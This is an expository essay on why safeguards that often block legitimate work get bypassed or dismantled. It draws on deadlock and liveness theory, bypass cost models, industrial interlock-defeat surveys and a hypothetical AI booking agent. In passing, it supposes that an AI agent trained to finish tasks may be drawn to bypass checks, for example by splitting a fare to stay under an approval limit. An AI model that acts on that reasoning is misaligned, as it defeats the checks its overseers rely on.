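# How frequently blocking safety mechanisms create pressure to bypass or dismantle them

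## What does it mean for a safety mechanism to leave no permitted action?

Many safety mechanisms work by preventing actions. A switch on the guard of a press cuts the power while the guard is open. A language model declines a request for dangerous instructions. A permission check stops an AI agent (a program in which a language model pursues a task by calling software tools) before the agent deletes a file or spends money. All of these mechanisms sometimes stop harmless work too, and people with work to finish may then bypass the mechanism or have it removed. According to one line of argument, a safeguard that often leaves no permitted way to do legitimate work will predictably be bypassed or removed, so a durable safeguard must always leave one. This argument depends on the meaning of "no permitted action", which has two readings that are easy to confuse.

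### A rule and the actions it permits

Computer scientists who study groups of software agents call a restriction on behaviour a "social law". Such a law divides the possible actions in any context into those it allows and those it does not, as Galimullin and Kuijer (2024), in *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, put it. A more explicit version comes from Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. For them a constraint is a pair (a, φ), where a is an action and φ is a condition on the state of the world, and the constraint forbids a whenever φ is true. A social law is a set of such pairs. If A is the set of all actions, then the permitted set in a state s is

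P(s) = { a in A : the law contains no pair (a, φ) with φ true in s }.

The guard switch on the press amounts to a single pair, the action "run the press" and the condition "the guard is open".

Some restrictions depend on past events as well as the present state. For example, a check might forbid payments once an agent has opened an unfamiliar email. Control theory handles such restrictions with a "supervisor", which *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game* (2020) defines as a function from the sequence of past events to the set of events that may come next. The supervisor cannot disable events outside its control, such as a part breaking.

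Suppose a company's AI agent has to book an employee's trip to a conference in Vienna. The agent can read the calendar, search for fares, and book in three ways. The company's permission check has three rules, each reasonable by itself.

| Booking call | Rule that forbids it | Would the booking have been safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Airline's website | No payments to sellers missing from the approved list | Yes: the list is out of date |
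| Rail operator | No purchase above €300 without a manager's approval | Yes: the ticket costs €340 and the manager would approve it |
| Online travel agency | No passport numbers to outside firms | No: the agency sells its customers' data |

A *block* occurs each time the agent tries one of these calls and the check prevents it. The blocks of the airline and rail bookings are *false blocks*, because those actions were safe and legitimate. The block of the travel agency is correct. After all three, the agent is in a *task deadlock*, meaning that it may still read the calendar and compare fares, but no permitted action gets the employee to Vienna.

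In a strict *deadlock*, the rules would also forbid searching, reading, waiting and ending the session, so P(s) would be empty. A mechanism is *deadlock-free* if P(s) contains at least one action in every situation that can arise. An *exit* is an action that stays available when the mechanism blocks the others. Here the exit could be a tool for asking the manager to approve the rail ticket, or a way to finish with a report that names the best fare and the blocking rule.

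The three rules in the trip example block every booking only in combination. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (2014), a paper on robot instructions, describes a similar case. Its robot must stay with any person it senses and radio for help, and must carry any hazardous item to the porch. When the robot is in the porch and senses a person but no hazardous item, its safety conditions together leave it no move. Removing any one of the conflicting conditions makes a working controller possible again. Likewise, dropping any one of the three trip rules, including the passport rule, would allow a booking, though the passport rule was the only one preventing harm.

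A system can still deadlock when its rules are enforced correctly. *A Process Algebra for Supervisory Coordination* (2011) describes a model production line whose supervisor meets its control requirements, yet the line still reaches a state where nothing further can happen. The remedy was to add a requirement that the line never deadlock, which meant accepting a new order only after a transport vehicle had loaded the previous finished product.

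In computing, "deadlock" most often means a resource deadlock, in which several processes each wait for something another one holds, as when driverless warehouse vehicles block one another's path. A task deadlock needs only one agent and a set of rules. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) distinguishes resource deadlock from *livelock*, where the agents stay active but make no effective progress. A task deadlock can look a lot like livelock from outside, since the booking agent may be very busy.

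### Why "stop" complicates the definition

Almost every real mechanism at least permits doing nothing. The press operator can walk away, and the booking agent can end its session. If stopping counts as an action, P(s) is never empty, and even a check that forbids everything else is deadlock-free by definition.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, relies on this point in its January 2026 text on how Claude should behave. The text lists a few "hard constraints", such as never giving serious help to people who seek weapons capable of mass casualties. Anthropic reasons that because these constraints only restrict actions, Claude can always comply with all of them at once, since "the null action of refusal" is compatible with every one. Anthropic adds that refusal may still conflict with Claude's other priorities, and elsewhere tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful answer as automatically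 safe. Refusal therefore prevents a strict deadlock but does not resolve a task deadlock.

Shoham and Tennenholtz encountered the same problem with mobile robots on an n by n grid. Forbidding all motion would prevent every collision, but they call such a law inappropriate because no robot could reach its destination. Their general criterion is stricter. It requires a law to let every agent plan a route from any "focal" state to any other, whatever the other agents do. Focal states are roughly the ones an agent may need to start from or reach. This criterion is close to an exact definition of freedom from task deadlock.

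Their traffic laws also show that a permitted action can exist and still be too slow to be useful. The simplest law sends all robots round an n by n grid in a single snaking loop. Robots never collide and can reach every destination, but the time grows with n², so on a 100 by 100 grid a robot may have to pass through nearly 10,000 squares to reach the one just behind it. A more elaborate law, for robots that can sense their neighbours and are few relative to the size of the grid, guarantees a route of about t + 2n time steps, where t is the time the robot would need alone. On the 100 by 100 grid, a destination 100 steps away then takes roughly 300 time steps to reach. The argument about safeguards therefore has to be about whether a *usable* permitted action exists.

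Control theorists formally distinguish the two kinds of deadlock. Jiao, Zhang and Cai (2021), in *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior*, call a controlled system "deadlock-free" if every permitted sequence of events can continue, and "nonblocking" if every permitted sequence can still lead to a marked state, such as a completed task. (A supervisor in a "nonblocking" system can still block actions.) In their example, a robot patrolling five zones must stay out of a dangerous zone, keep inspecting a critical one, and return to a charging zone. A supervisor they derive by existing methods always leaves the robot a next move but lets it circle forever without recharging.

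In practice, the question is usually about task deadlock. A recent test of coding agents provides an example. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took solvable software repair tasks and altered the environment, such as by making the source folder read-only so that only someone with higher privileges could restore access. The agent can still run commands and read the code, but it cannot save the repair. These obstacles are environment faults rather than safeguards, but a refused write is much the same event in either case. Some of the injected faults clear when the agent retries. In the terms used here, those would be blocks without a task deadlock, because retrying is a permitted action that advances the work.

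In one version of the test, Chen and colleagues also gave the agent an exit, a tool that ends the run and files a ticket for a human. The ticket has fields for the obstacle, the evidence, the attempts so far, the help the agent needs and the point at which work can resume.

### Safety and liveness

*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) traces the idea behind these distinctions to a 1977 paper by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. A *safety property* requires that some "bad thing" never happens while a program runs, and a *liveness property* requires that some "good thing" eventually does.

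In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. If an execution violates a safety property, it does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation can repair the violation. By contrast, P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some continuation β such that αβ belongs to P, so it can still be satisfied whatever has happened so far. They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

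For the trip to Vienna, "no payment to an unapproved seller" is a safety property, because a single payment breaks it at a definite moment. "The employee eventually gets a ticket" is a liveness property, because no finite delay disproves it. (Real tasks have deadlines, and strictly speaking "a ticket by Friday" is a safety property, since its failure has a date. The looser usage, in which liveness simply means that the work gets done, is good enough here.)

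A mechanism made only of prohibitions can guarantee only safety properties. The software newsletter Computer Things notes that a system satisfies all of its safety properties if it "just sits there and does nothing", but that such a system never does anything good either. Alpern and Schneider class even freedom from deadlock as a safety property, with deadlock as the bad thing that must never happen. Proving that a mechanism is deadlock-free therefore doesn't prove that any task will ever get done.

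*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) applies the distinction to AI agents. In its example, a user asks a multi-agent financial planner to draw up a budget and invest $1,000. One safety property is that the agent executing the investment does not act before another agent has calculated the risk. One liveness property is that every request eventually gets a final response, which prevents permanent deadlock. The value of a liveness guarantee depends on the outcome it promises. A message that no permitted booking exists would satisfy "every request gets a response" but not "the employee gets a ticket". An exit secures the weaker guarantee and may or may not lead to the stronger one.

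### Blocking, warning and four responses

Everything so far concerns mechanisms that prevent actions, which include refusals, permission checks and *interlocks*, devices that keep a machine from running unless a safety condition holds. An alarm tells a person that something may be wrong but leaves every action open, so an alarm alone cannot produce a deadlock of either kind. Its drawback is that it interrupts people, and its typical failure is *alarm fatigue*, in which people respond less after hearing many alarms that need no action. Software often mixes the two designs. A warning box that the user can click away works like an alarm, while a *hard stop*, which the user cannot override at the point of work, works like an interlock. A prompt that holds an agent's action until a person approves it is also a block, but the approval provides a way to proceed.

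People can respond to an unwelcome safeguard in four ways, and evidence about one may not apply to another. *Ignoring* means carrying on as if there had been no signal, which is possible with a warning but not with a block. *Bypassing* means getting round a mechanism that stays in place, once or permanently. The employee without a ticket might pay with her own card and claim the money back, or the agent might split the €340 fare into two purchases below the limit. *Dismantling* means removing, switching off or weakening the mechanism itself, as when an administrator deletes the passport rule. *Leaving* means switching to another product, as when the department signs up for a different booking agent. The original check is then still intact but no longer protects anyone.

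### The argument in steps

Blocks lead to these responses through the *incentive to bypass*, which is whatever a person gains in time, effort or output by working without the safeguard. Game theory has a comparable idea in Tennenholtz (1998), which calls a social law stable if it makes deviation irrational for those under it. People gain little by deviating from a rule that leaves them a permitted action nearly as good as the forbidden one. If the rule leaves no permitted action, they gain the whole value of the task by deviating, less the risk and trouble of the bypass.

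1. Frequent blocks of legitimate work impose costs. Work arrives late or not at all, and someone has to spend time on the obstacle.
2. Those costs create an incentive to bypass, for the people who bear them and perhaps for an AI agent trained to complete tasks.
3. Bypasses tend to be lasting, and they remove protection against real dangers too. A guard switch that someone has taped down to clear one jam stays taped down when a hand is in the press.
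4. An exit that is always available lowers the incentive, because the legitimate task can still move forward, if more slowly, with the safeguard in place.
5. Therefore safeguards need to be deadlock-free to survive.

If "deadlock-free" has its strict meaning, any mechanism that lets people stop already qualifies, so the conclusion adds almost no requirement. To be useful, it has to mean that the permitted action either advances the task or hands it to someone who can. "Survive" has to mean that the safeguard stays in use, since the taped-down switch is still attached to the machine but no longer works as a safeguard.

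## Why would frequent blocking lead people to remove a safeguard?

If a danger is rare, most of the work that even an accurate safeguard blocks is harmless. It therefore repeatedly stops users needlessly, and a lasting workaround can seem like less trouble than dealing with each block.

### Why most blocks are false

Consider an invented example. A technician performs 1,000 actions a month that pass through a safety mechanism, and one of them is dangerous. The mechanism blocks 90% of dangerous actions and only 0.5% of safe ones. An average month then brings

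- 999 × 0.005 ≈ 5 false blocks, and
- 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 true blocks.

About 85% of the blocks are false, even though the mechanism classifies more than 99% of all actions correctly. If its errors are independent, the chance of a month without a false block is 0.995^999, or about 0.7%.

In general, if p is the share of actions that are dangerous, c the share of dangerous actions that the mechanism blocks, and f the share of safe actions that it blocks, then

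share of blocks that are false = f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp].

When p is this small, raising c hardly reduces the share of blocks that are false. Even if the mechanism blocked every dangerous action, 83% of its blocks would still be false. To make half of the blocks correct, the designer would have to bring f below 0.09%, or roughly one false block in 1,100 safe actions.

Users may also fail to recognise when a block is correct. When a correct block prevents an accident, nothing happens afterwards, so to the technician it can look just like the other five.

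Assuming that errors are independent probably understates the pressure to bypass the mechanism. False blocks are likely to cluster on unusual jobs, so one technician may rarely be blocked while another is blocked every day. Even if the average is five a month, a few people may have a much stronger reason to bypass the check than that average suggests.

### The decision to bypass

Suppose the technician could disable the check for good. Let n be the number of false blocks a month, k the cost of each one, and E the one-off effort of the bypass. Let s be the expected penalty per month (the chance of getting caught times the sanction) and d the added danger per month, as the technician perceives it. After T months the net gain from the bypass is

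G = T(nk − s − d) − E.

If the bracket is positive, the bypass pays off once T exceeds E / (nk − s − d).

In the invented example, each false block wastes 12 minutes, and the bypass takes two hours to set up. The technician estimates a 1% chance per month of getting caught, considers the sanction about as bad as losing ten hours, and treats the added danger as equivalent to losing four minutes a month. The right-hand column below shows the case where a colleague can approve a blocked action, which reduces the time lost per false block to two minutes.

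| | No exit | With an exit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of five false blocks a month | 60 min | 10 min |
| Expected penalty per month | 6 min | 6 min |
| Perceived added danger per month | 4 min | 4 min |
| Monthly gain from a bypass | 50 min | 0 min |
| Time to recover the two hours of effort | 2.4 months | never |

The blocks take up the technician's time every month, but the bypass requires the effort E only once. Even a laborious bypass is therefore worthwhile for the technician if the job lasts long enough. The frequency of blocks matters because one bypass prevents repeated blocks. If the check switched itself back on after every action, and each new bypass took 15 minutes, nobody would gain by bypassing a 12-minute block, however often it occurred. With a lasting bypass, halving the number of false blocks increases the time needed to make up for E from 2.4 months to six.

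Dismantling a check can make up for the time it takes much sooner than bypassing it, because one person's work frees many others. If an administrator can delete the check for 40 technicians with the same two hours of work, the technicians together will have saved that much time by the second working day.

The weak point in the technician's reasoning is d. Suppose that one in 100 dangerous actions that get through causes an accident, and that an accident does as much harm as losing 200 hours of work. The true added danger is then 0.9 × 0.01 × 200 hours, or 108 minutes a month, which outweighs the time the bypass saves. Technicians are slow to learn this from experience, since about 90% of those who disable the check will go a full year without an accident. Some of the harm may also fall on other people, and even a well-informed technician might not count it.

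An employer could try to raise s instead. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) describes how many organisations do this for information security, by writing policies that forbid behaviour and punishing employees who don't comply. In the example, the expected penalty would have to rise from 6 minutes to 56 to cancel the gain. That might be feasible with close monitoring, but the technician would still lose an hour a month to false blocks and would have a new reason to hide any bypass.

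### A stricter mechanism can protect less

If a mechanism blocks a share c of dangerous actions while it is active, and a share r of users disable it, it blocks c(1 − r) of all dangerous actions. Suppose one mechanism blocks 90% of dangerous actions while active, but its false blocks lead 30% of users to disable it. It then blocks 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of all dangerous actions. If another mechanism blocks only 75% while active but just 5% of users disable it, it blocks 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71%.

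The strict mechanism would provide more coverage in this comparison if fewer than about 21% of users disabled it. Tightening a mechanism increases coverage as long as the proportional rise in dangers blocked exceeds the proportional fall in users who keep it on.

The calculation assumes that the people who disable the mechanism face an average share of the danger. They may well face more if unusual jobs are both riskier and more likely to trigger false blocks. If the 30% who disable the strict mechanism account for half of all dangerous actions, its coverage drops to 45%. When a manager decides for a whole site, the 30% is instead the chance that everyone there loses the protection at once.

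An exit offers a way out of this trade-off, though at some price. Suppose an approval step reduces the share of users who disable the strict mechanism from 30% to 5%, but the approvers wrongly wave through a tenth of the dangerous actions that it blocks. Coverage is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 77%, which is better than either mechanism without the exit. If approvers waved through a third, it would be worse than both. (0.9 × 0.67 × 0.95 is about 57%.)

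### What operators weigh when they remove a barrier

*Theory of Safety-Related Violations of System Barriers* (Polet, Vanderhaegen and Wieringa, 2002) presents a similar model of the bypass decision in industrial safety. The "cost" of crossing a barrier is the immediate extra effort, the "benefit" is what the operator gains afterwards, and the "possible deficit" is the harm that may follow once the protection is gone. All three come from comparing the severity (for instance, of workload or danger) of the operator's own procedure with that of the prescribed one. A fall in severity counts as a benefit, a rise up to some threshold as a cost, and a rise beyond that threshold as a deficit. The operator's choice depends on a utility function of all three, but the theory does not specify its exact form.

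Polet and colleagues then rate how likely operators are to cross a barrier under each of the eight combinations of high and low benefit, cost and deficit. They rate the likelihood as high in all four combinations with a high benefit and low in the other four. If these ratings are right, removing the benefit of a bypass, as an exit does, matters more than making the bypass difficult. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and in three of the four high-benefit cases they consider the outcome undetermined and choose "high" as the worst case.

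In the field observations behind the theory, operators bypassed signs and written procedures more often than guards and interlocks, because ignoring a procedure takes little effort. Guards and interlocks are harder to bypass, but they also get in the way more, so removing them brings a greater benefit.

One observed case is cleaning a roll on an industrial printing press. The procedure requires the operator to put on rubber gloves, press the emergency stop, clean and dry the visible part of the roll, release the stop, turn the roll a little further and repeat. The full shortcut is to skip the gloves and clean the roll while it turns. This saves 90 seconds, or 57% of the time, but exposes the operator's hands to solvent and to a moving roll that can crush them.

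The prescribed procedure here prevents a real danger and gets the roll clean in a little over two and a half minutes, so there is no deadlock. Even a safeguard that never blocks wrongly can therefore give people a reason to bypass it if it makes the permitted action slow. This supports the weaker claim that burdensome safeguards encourage bypasses, but it counts against the idea that a permitted way to finish the task is enough to prevent them.

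Polet and colleagues also consider what happens to a shortcut over time. Users come to accept some working conditions that the designer never considered, and others that the designer expressly ruled out. Polet and Vanderhaegen, with the safety researcher René Amalberti, developed this idea under the name "border-line tolerated conditions of use". It adds a social element to the decision model. Once colleagues and supervisors tolerate a shortcut, the expected penalty s falls towards zero, and a new operator may learn the shortcut as the normal way to do the job.

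A simulator experiment gives some evidence on how people choose. Zhang, Polet and Vanderhaegen (2002), in *Toward a Decision Making Support of Barrier Removal*, had 20 people control simulated train traffic, first with every safety signal active and then with the freedom to remove signals they judged removable. The average removal rates differed enormously:

| Signals | Average removal rate |
|---|---|
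| At the depots | 69.2% |
| At the shunting points | 31.3% |
| Controlling flow in and out of the areas where products are processed | 18.9% |
| Stop signals in those areas | 0.6% |

Participants kept nearly all the stop signals even though the experimenters had allowed them to remove any of them, so people evidently don't remove everything that gets in their way. After working without the barriers they had chosen to remove, participants tended to rate the benefit of removal higher than before and its cost lower. The differences were mostly small, but if they hold up, trying a bypass once makes the next one more attractive.

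The same study gives much weaker evidence that the three-part model can predict removal. Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network on participants' ratings of benefit, cost and deficit for three families of signals, then used it to predict who would remove signals from the remaining family. They report an error of 10% because the network predicted ten removals and eight took place. But it was right about only 12 of the 20 participants, no better than predicting that nobody would remove anything. The experiment also didn't vary how often each signal blocked legitimate moves, so it cannot show that frequency drove the removals.

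### A limited willingness to comply

Research on information security suggests that the burdens of the many safeguards office workers face add up. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) interviewed 17 employees of two companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for themselves and those they perceived for the organisation. The researchers conclude that each employee has a limited "compliance budget" and stops complying once security demands have used it up. They advise organisations to manage it like a financial budget.

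According to *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this research, the burden users perceive matters more than the burden an observer could measure, and it accumulates over tasks such as handling passwords, encrypting files and installing patches. One example in the slides is a British railway company's brochure with a photograph that showed passwords on a whiteboard. *By revisiting security training through economics principles* (2020), an article on the University College London blog Bentham's Gaze, likewise describes employees who find security rules unworkable and create their own alternatives.

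In the decision model above, whether people keep a safeguard depends only on its own blocks. With a shared budget, it also depends on the burden from other safeguards. Suppose an employee will spend an hour a month on security, and passwords, encryption and patches already take 50 minutes. A new check that takes 15 minutes would exceed the budget, although the same check would be tolerable in a company with fewer rules. The employee may also cut back on whichever safeguard is easiest to avoid, which need not be the one that blocks most often. A mechanism that gives people a good way out of a block could still be bypassed or removed because of the burden from all the others.

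Seventeen interviews can suggest such a pattern, but they cannot measure it, establish where the threshold lies, or show whether people have a single budget rather than separate reasons for ignoring separate rules.

### Drift without a decision

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher in industrial safety, thought that safeguards often erode without anyone deciding to bypass them. His account differs from the models so far, which assume that somebody weighs up a bypass and chooses it. *Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) describes work as movement within three boundaries: economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. Management pushes away from economic failure and workers push away from excessive effort, and both pressures move work towards the safety boundary.

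Local conditions change from day to day, so people constantly adjust how they work. Rasmussen compares these adjustments to the random "Brownian" motion of gas molecules. Some turn out to be easier and cheaper, and people keep those. Their work therefore gradually moves towards the boundary, and an accident may follow if someone crosses it and cannot go back.

Layers of protection can hide this migration. If a plant has several independent defences, a person who violates one usually sees no effect because the others still hold. How safe the violation is depends on what people in other departments have done to those other defences, and the person can't see that. Rasmussen concludes that under cost pressure such defences "are likely to degenerate systematically through time". In the decision model, redundancy keeps the perceived danger d low while the true danger grows.

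Rasmussen's main illustration is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987. In a diagram, he traces the accident to decisions about vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passenger numbers, scheduling and the crew's working patterns. People in different parts of the system were each trying to be cost-effective, and none could easily see how their choices combined. He thinks that if an extra safety measure had removed the immediate cause of such an accident, another cause would very likely have set it off later.

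Similar pressures act on the institutions that are supposed to enforce safety. Rasmussen describes how a depressed shipping market in the 1980s left insurers and national administrations "neutralised by competition", while shipowners influenced the classification societies that certify ships.

This theory gives another reason to doubt strict safeguards. When a designer widens the margin between normal work and the point where workers lose control, people tend to adapt and use up the margin. Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary visible and let workers practise near it, because excessive margins are likely to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure. Safety campaigns can counter the drift toward the boundary, but only while they continue.

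Rasmussen's evidence is limited because it comes largely from accident investigations, which leave out organisations that felt the same pressures but kept their defences intact. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem*, a later study, reproduces the drift in a computer simulation. This shows that the mechanism is coherent, but it is weak evidence of how common drift is, because the modellers built in the pressures that Rasmussen described. In the theory, false blocks are only one source of effort among many, and a safeguard that never produced them would still erode if it took enough time or money.

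The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines the loss of the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and each successful flight made further damage seem more ordinary. Vaughan calls this the *normalisation of deviance*, meaning that a group comes to treat as normal something it would once have considered a warning.

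Before the Challenger accident, NASA had also formally blocked launches. In 1985 it placed a constraint on them because of the seal damage, so a flight could go ahead only if the responsible manager resolved the problem or waived the constraint. He waived it for six flights in a row before the accident. The waiver was an exit in the sense used here, because it left the constraint officially in force but removed most of its protective effect.

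### Individual, designer or organisation?

These theories disagree about who causes the loss of a safeguard. Polet and colleagues treat crossing a barrier as intentional, but they direct their advice to the designer, who should minimise the benefit of crossing, make crossing as burdensome as possible, and make the possible harm more apparent. Beautement and colleagues also start from individual choices, and make security managers responsible for changing them. Rasmussen thinks looking for a culprit is mostly unhelpful. He argues that investigators will always find someone who broke a rule before an accident, because workers practically never follow rules to the letter. He notes that civil servants can go on strike simply by "working-according-to-rules".

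Vaughan disagrees more fundamentally with the decision models. She argues that the people at NASA and its contractor were not calculating that a violation would benefit them. They were mostly following their organisation's procedures, but the level of risk considered acceptable there had shifted. If she is right, nobody in such cases compares nk with s + d, and raising the penalty for violations would not affect people who believe they are complying.

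Whether rule-breakers are doing anything wrong is also disputed. Regulators usually tighten the rules after a disaster because they assume that the rules were good and that the people who broke them were at fault. Mascini (2005), in *The Blameworthiness of Health and Safety Rule Violations*, found that the reasons workers at a coke factory gave for breaking rules cast doubt on both assumptions. Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, describes such workers as being in a double bind, since they can cause harm either by following a procedure in a situation it doesn't fit or by adapting it badly. Tightening the rules may make the bind worse, because more rules generally forbid more legitimate actions.

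The theories also predict different results when someone adds an exit to a safeguard. The decision models predict that bypasses should become rarer as soon as the exit makes false blocks easy enough to resolve. Vaughan's account suggests that little will change where a group already regards the bypass as normal, and that a group may come to use the exit routinely, as NASA did with its waivers. Rasmussen's theory implies that the exit will help at first, but that people will then spend less and less time on each approval, under the same pressure that affects everything else.

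## How often do operators defeat machine interlocks, and why?

Factory machines are a good place to test these theories because an inspector can often see whether a safeguard still works and, if it doesn't, ask the operator why. A modern lathe or milling machine usually has a sliding door between the operator and the moving parts. The interlock is a switch with one half on the door and the other on the frame, and the motor can run only while the two halves meet. If the parts take a while to stop, a bolt may also hold the door shut until they do.

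During normal production this rule hinders the operator little, since the machine cuts by itself behind the door. Other jobs bring a person close to moving parts. Someone setting up a lathe moves a tool slowly towards the turning workpiece and watches for the moment they touch. Someone clearing a fault may have to see the mechanism move to find out where it jams. The interlock allows the door to be open or the machine to run, but never both at once, so a job that needs both is in a task deadlock.

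Germany's public accident insurers asked 839 safety professionals which tasks most often lead workers to "defeat" safeguards, the engineering term for bypassing or dismantling them. According to *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024), from the insurers' umbrella organisation, DGUV, 63% named troubleshooting and fault clearing, 52% named setting up and adjusting, and 51% named repair.

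### An estimate of 37%

The best-known figure on defeat comes from HVBG, a federation of German accident insurers that later became part of DGUV. Accident investigations had suggested that workers were deliberately disabling safeguards, but nobody could say reliably how often or why. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) used a general questionnaire to survey the opinions of roughly 1,000 safety experts and a special one to record the details of about 200 machines.

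The study became famous for the figure 37%, but later accounts differ on what it measures. HVBG's own press release, still on DGUV's website, applies it to "at least 37% of all stationary industrial machines". Ralf Apfeld's article *Machine safety* (2012), in the German standards newsletter KANBrief, applies it to protective devices instead. In the original questionnaire, which DGUV publishes with the study's appendices, respondents estimated what percentage of the protective devices on machines was permanently defeated and what percentage was temporarily defeated. The average answers were 14.1% and 22.7%, which add up to 36.8%. The figure therefore refers to devices, includes temporary defeat, and is slightly under 37%.

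The figure is also an estimate rather than a count. Opinions differed widely, with standard deviations of about 15 percentage points for permanent defeat and 20 for temporary defeat. Safety specialists employed by companies put the total at about 32%, and the insurers' inspectors put it at 38%. The "experts" were 940 people from or responsible for metalworking companies, and about a third of them were simply participants in training courses, according to the main text of the study (also available from DGUV). The second questionnaire, which covered 202 machines, can't be used to check the estimate because inspectors filled it in only where they found a defeated safeguard or workers pointed one out.

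### Has defeat become rarer?

DGUV's research institute for occupational safety, IFA, repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022. The two surveys look comparable but differ in several ways.

| | Answers from 2004 | Answers from 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 940 | 839 |
| Sector | Metalworking | All sectors |
| Share of what? | Protective devices | Machines |
| Permanently defeated | 14.1% | 10% |
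| Temporarily defeated | 22.7% | 17.2% |
| Total | 36.8% | 27.2% |

Much of the apparent fall of ten percentage points comes from adding sectors where defeat is less common. In the newer survey, respondents from wood and metal companies estimated the total at 39.6%. The newer survey also counted affected machines rather than defeated devices. A machine with four safeguards counts as affected if one of them is defeated, so the share of affected machines will normally be higher than the share of defeated devices. Even with 39.6% of machines affected, the share of defeated devices could therefore be smaller than in 2004.

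When DGUV asked directly about the past ten years, 57% of respondents thought that defeat had declined, 19% thought it had increased, and the rest saw no change. These answers rely on memory and come from people whose job is to prevent defeat, so they may be optimistic. A modest decline seems more likely than not, but two opinion surveys with different questions cannot establish one.

### Was there a permitted way to do the job?

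If task deadlock is the main cause, operators should mostly defeat safeguards on machines that give them no safe way to do the job. The special questionnaire asked about this. In the engineering chapter of the study, DGUV publishes the following breakdown:

| When operators worked with a defeated safeguard | Machines | No safe way to do the task | Safe way available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic production | 100 | 60 | 40 |
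| Setting up, programming and other special modes | 82 | 63 | 19 |

An earlier chapter of the same study contradicts this figure. It puts the share of machines without a safe solution at only 30% to 40%, which would mean that most operators had a permitted way to do the job and ignored it. The lower figure seems to come from subtracting totals. The appendices show that respondents reported a safe solution for automatic operation on 70 machines, and that operators had defeated safeguards in that mode on 100, which leaves 30. For setting up, the same subtraction gives 101 − 62 = 39. But some of the 70 machines may not have been among the 100. The table above follows the same machines through both questions, so it is probably more reliable.

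Even the better figures are uncertain, because respondents had to tick the tasks for which a safe solution existed, so a skipped question looks the same as an answer of "none". The lack of a safe solution also doesn't always make the job impossible. An operator can often set up a machine with the door shut by running it briefly, stopping it, opening the door to look, and starting again. When the researchers asked operators what they gained from defeating the interlock, only about 9% of the answers were that the work required it.

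A rival explanation is that operators want to work faster. Respondents to the general questionnaire gave 1,605 reasons in their own words, and 43% of these were about speed (22% saving time, 14% pressure of time or performance, and 7% higher output). Another 22% were about convenience or making the work easier, 11% were about poor ergonomics, and 10% were about making a particular operating mode easier, which is the reason closest to a deadlock. These were mostly theories about other people's behaviour, but operators themselves gave similar answers. About a quarter named faster work or higher productivity, and the share rises to about 40% if quicker fault clearing and quicker setting up are included.

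A person who has no safe way to set up a machine may well say that defeating the guard saves time, so reasons about speed do not rule out a deadlock. The machines that did have a safe solution are better evidence for the rival explanation. They made up 40% of those in automatic production and 23% of those in special modes. In automatic production, users of computer-controlled (CNC) lathes and milling machines usually complained that the safeguard slowed the work. On machining centres, which combine several cutting operations, the usual complaint was that the guard blocked the view. The researchers were sceptical of this complaint, since coolant and flying chips hide the workpiece even when the door is open.

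Speed alone can be a strong motive for defeating a safeguard. Operators estimated that clearing a fault takes 59% longer on average with the safeguard working, although only 68 answered and their answers ranged from no difference to 600%. Defeating the safeguard took about 12 minutes on average, which is the one-off effort E in the earlier decision model. At those averages, a fault that takes ten minutes to clear with the safeguard defeated takes nearly 16 with it working, so the time saved over two such faults roughly equals the time spent defeating it.

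In 69% of cases, workers who had defeated a safeguard for a particular task also did not restore it for automatic production, even though about 90% of the defeats were quick to reverse. Operators rated the added danger at 2.5 on average on a scale from 1 to 6, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. In Australia, SafeWork SA's *Dangers of bypassing safety devices* describes a worker who became trapped inside a CNC machine and suffered broken ribs after someone had overridden the door interlock.

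### Supervisors and machine makers

Many supervisors knowingly leave safeguards defeated. In the German study of 202 cases, about 60% of respondents said the company tolerated the defeat of safeguards, and 14% said it expected operators to defeat them. Operators' pay depended on output in only about 28% of cases, so piece rates cannot be the main source of the pressure to work faster. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to disable the safeguard.

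In the newer survey, respondents at companies where superiors tolerated defeat at least sometimes estimated that 33% of machines had defeated safeguards, against 22.9% at companies where superiors did not. In the first group, 36.8% reported an accident caused by defeat, compared with 17.9% in the second. DGUV takes this as a sign of managers' "huge influence". That may be right, but one person answered all the questions for each company, and superiors may also tolerate defeat because their machines are hard to use without it.

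Small British engineering companies show a similar mixture of causes. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, had its laboratory study why operators defeat interlocks on CNC (computer-controlled) machines. In this sample, the machines whose interlocks workers commonly defeated were "semi-CNC", which combine manual and computer control. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* lists the typical tasks during which workers did this as setting, proving (testing a new program), removing metal chips, and deburring (removing sharp edges). Both managers and operators regarded defeating interlocks as the norm.

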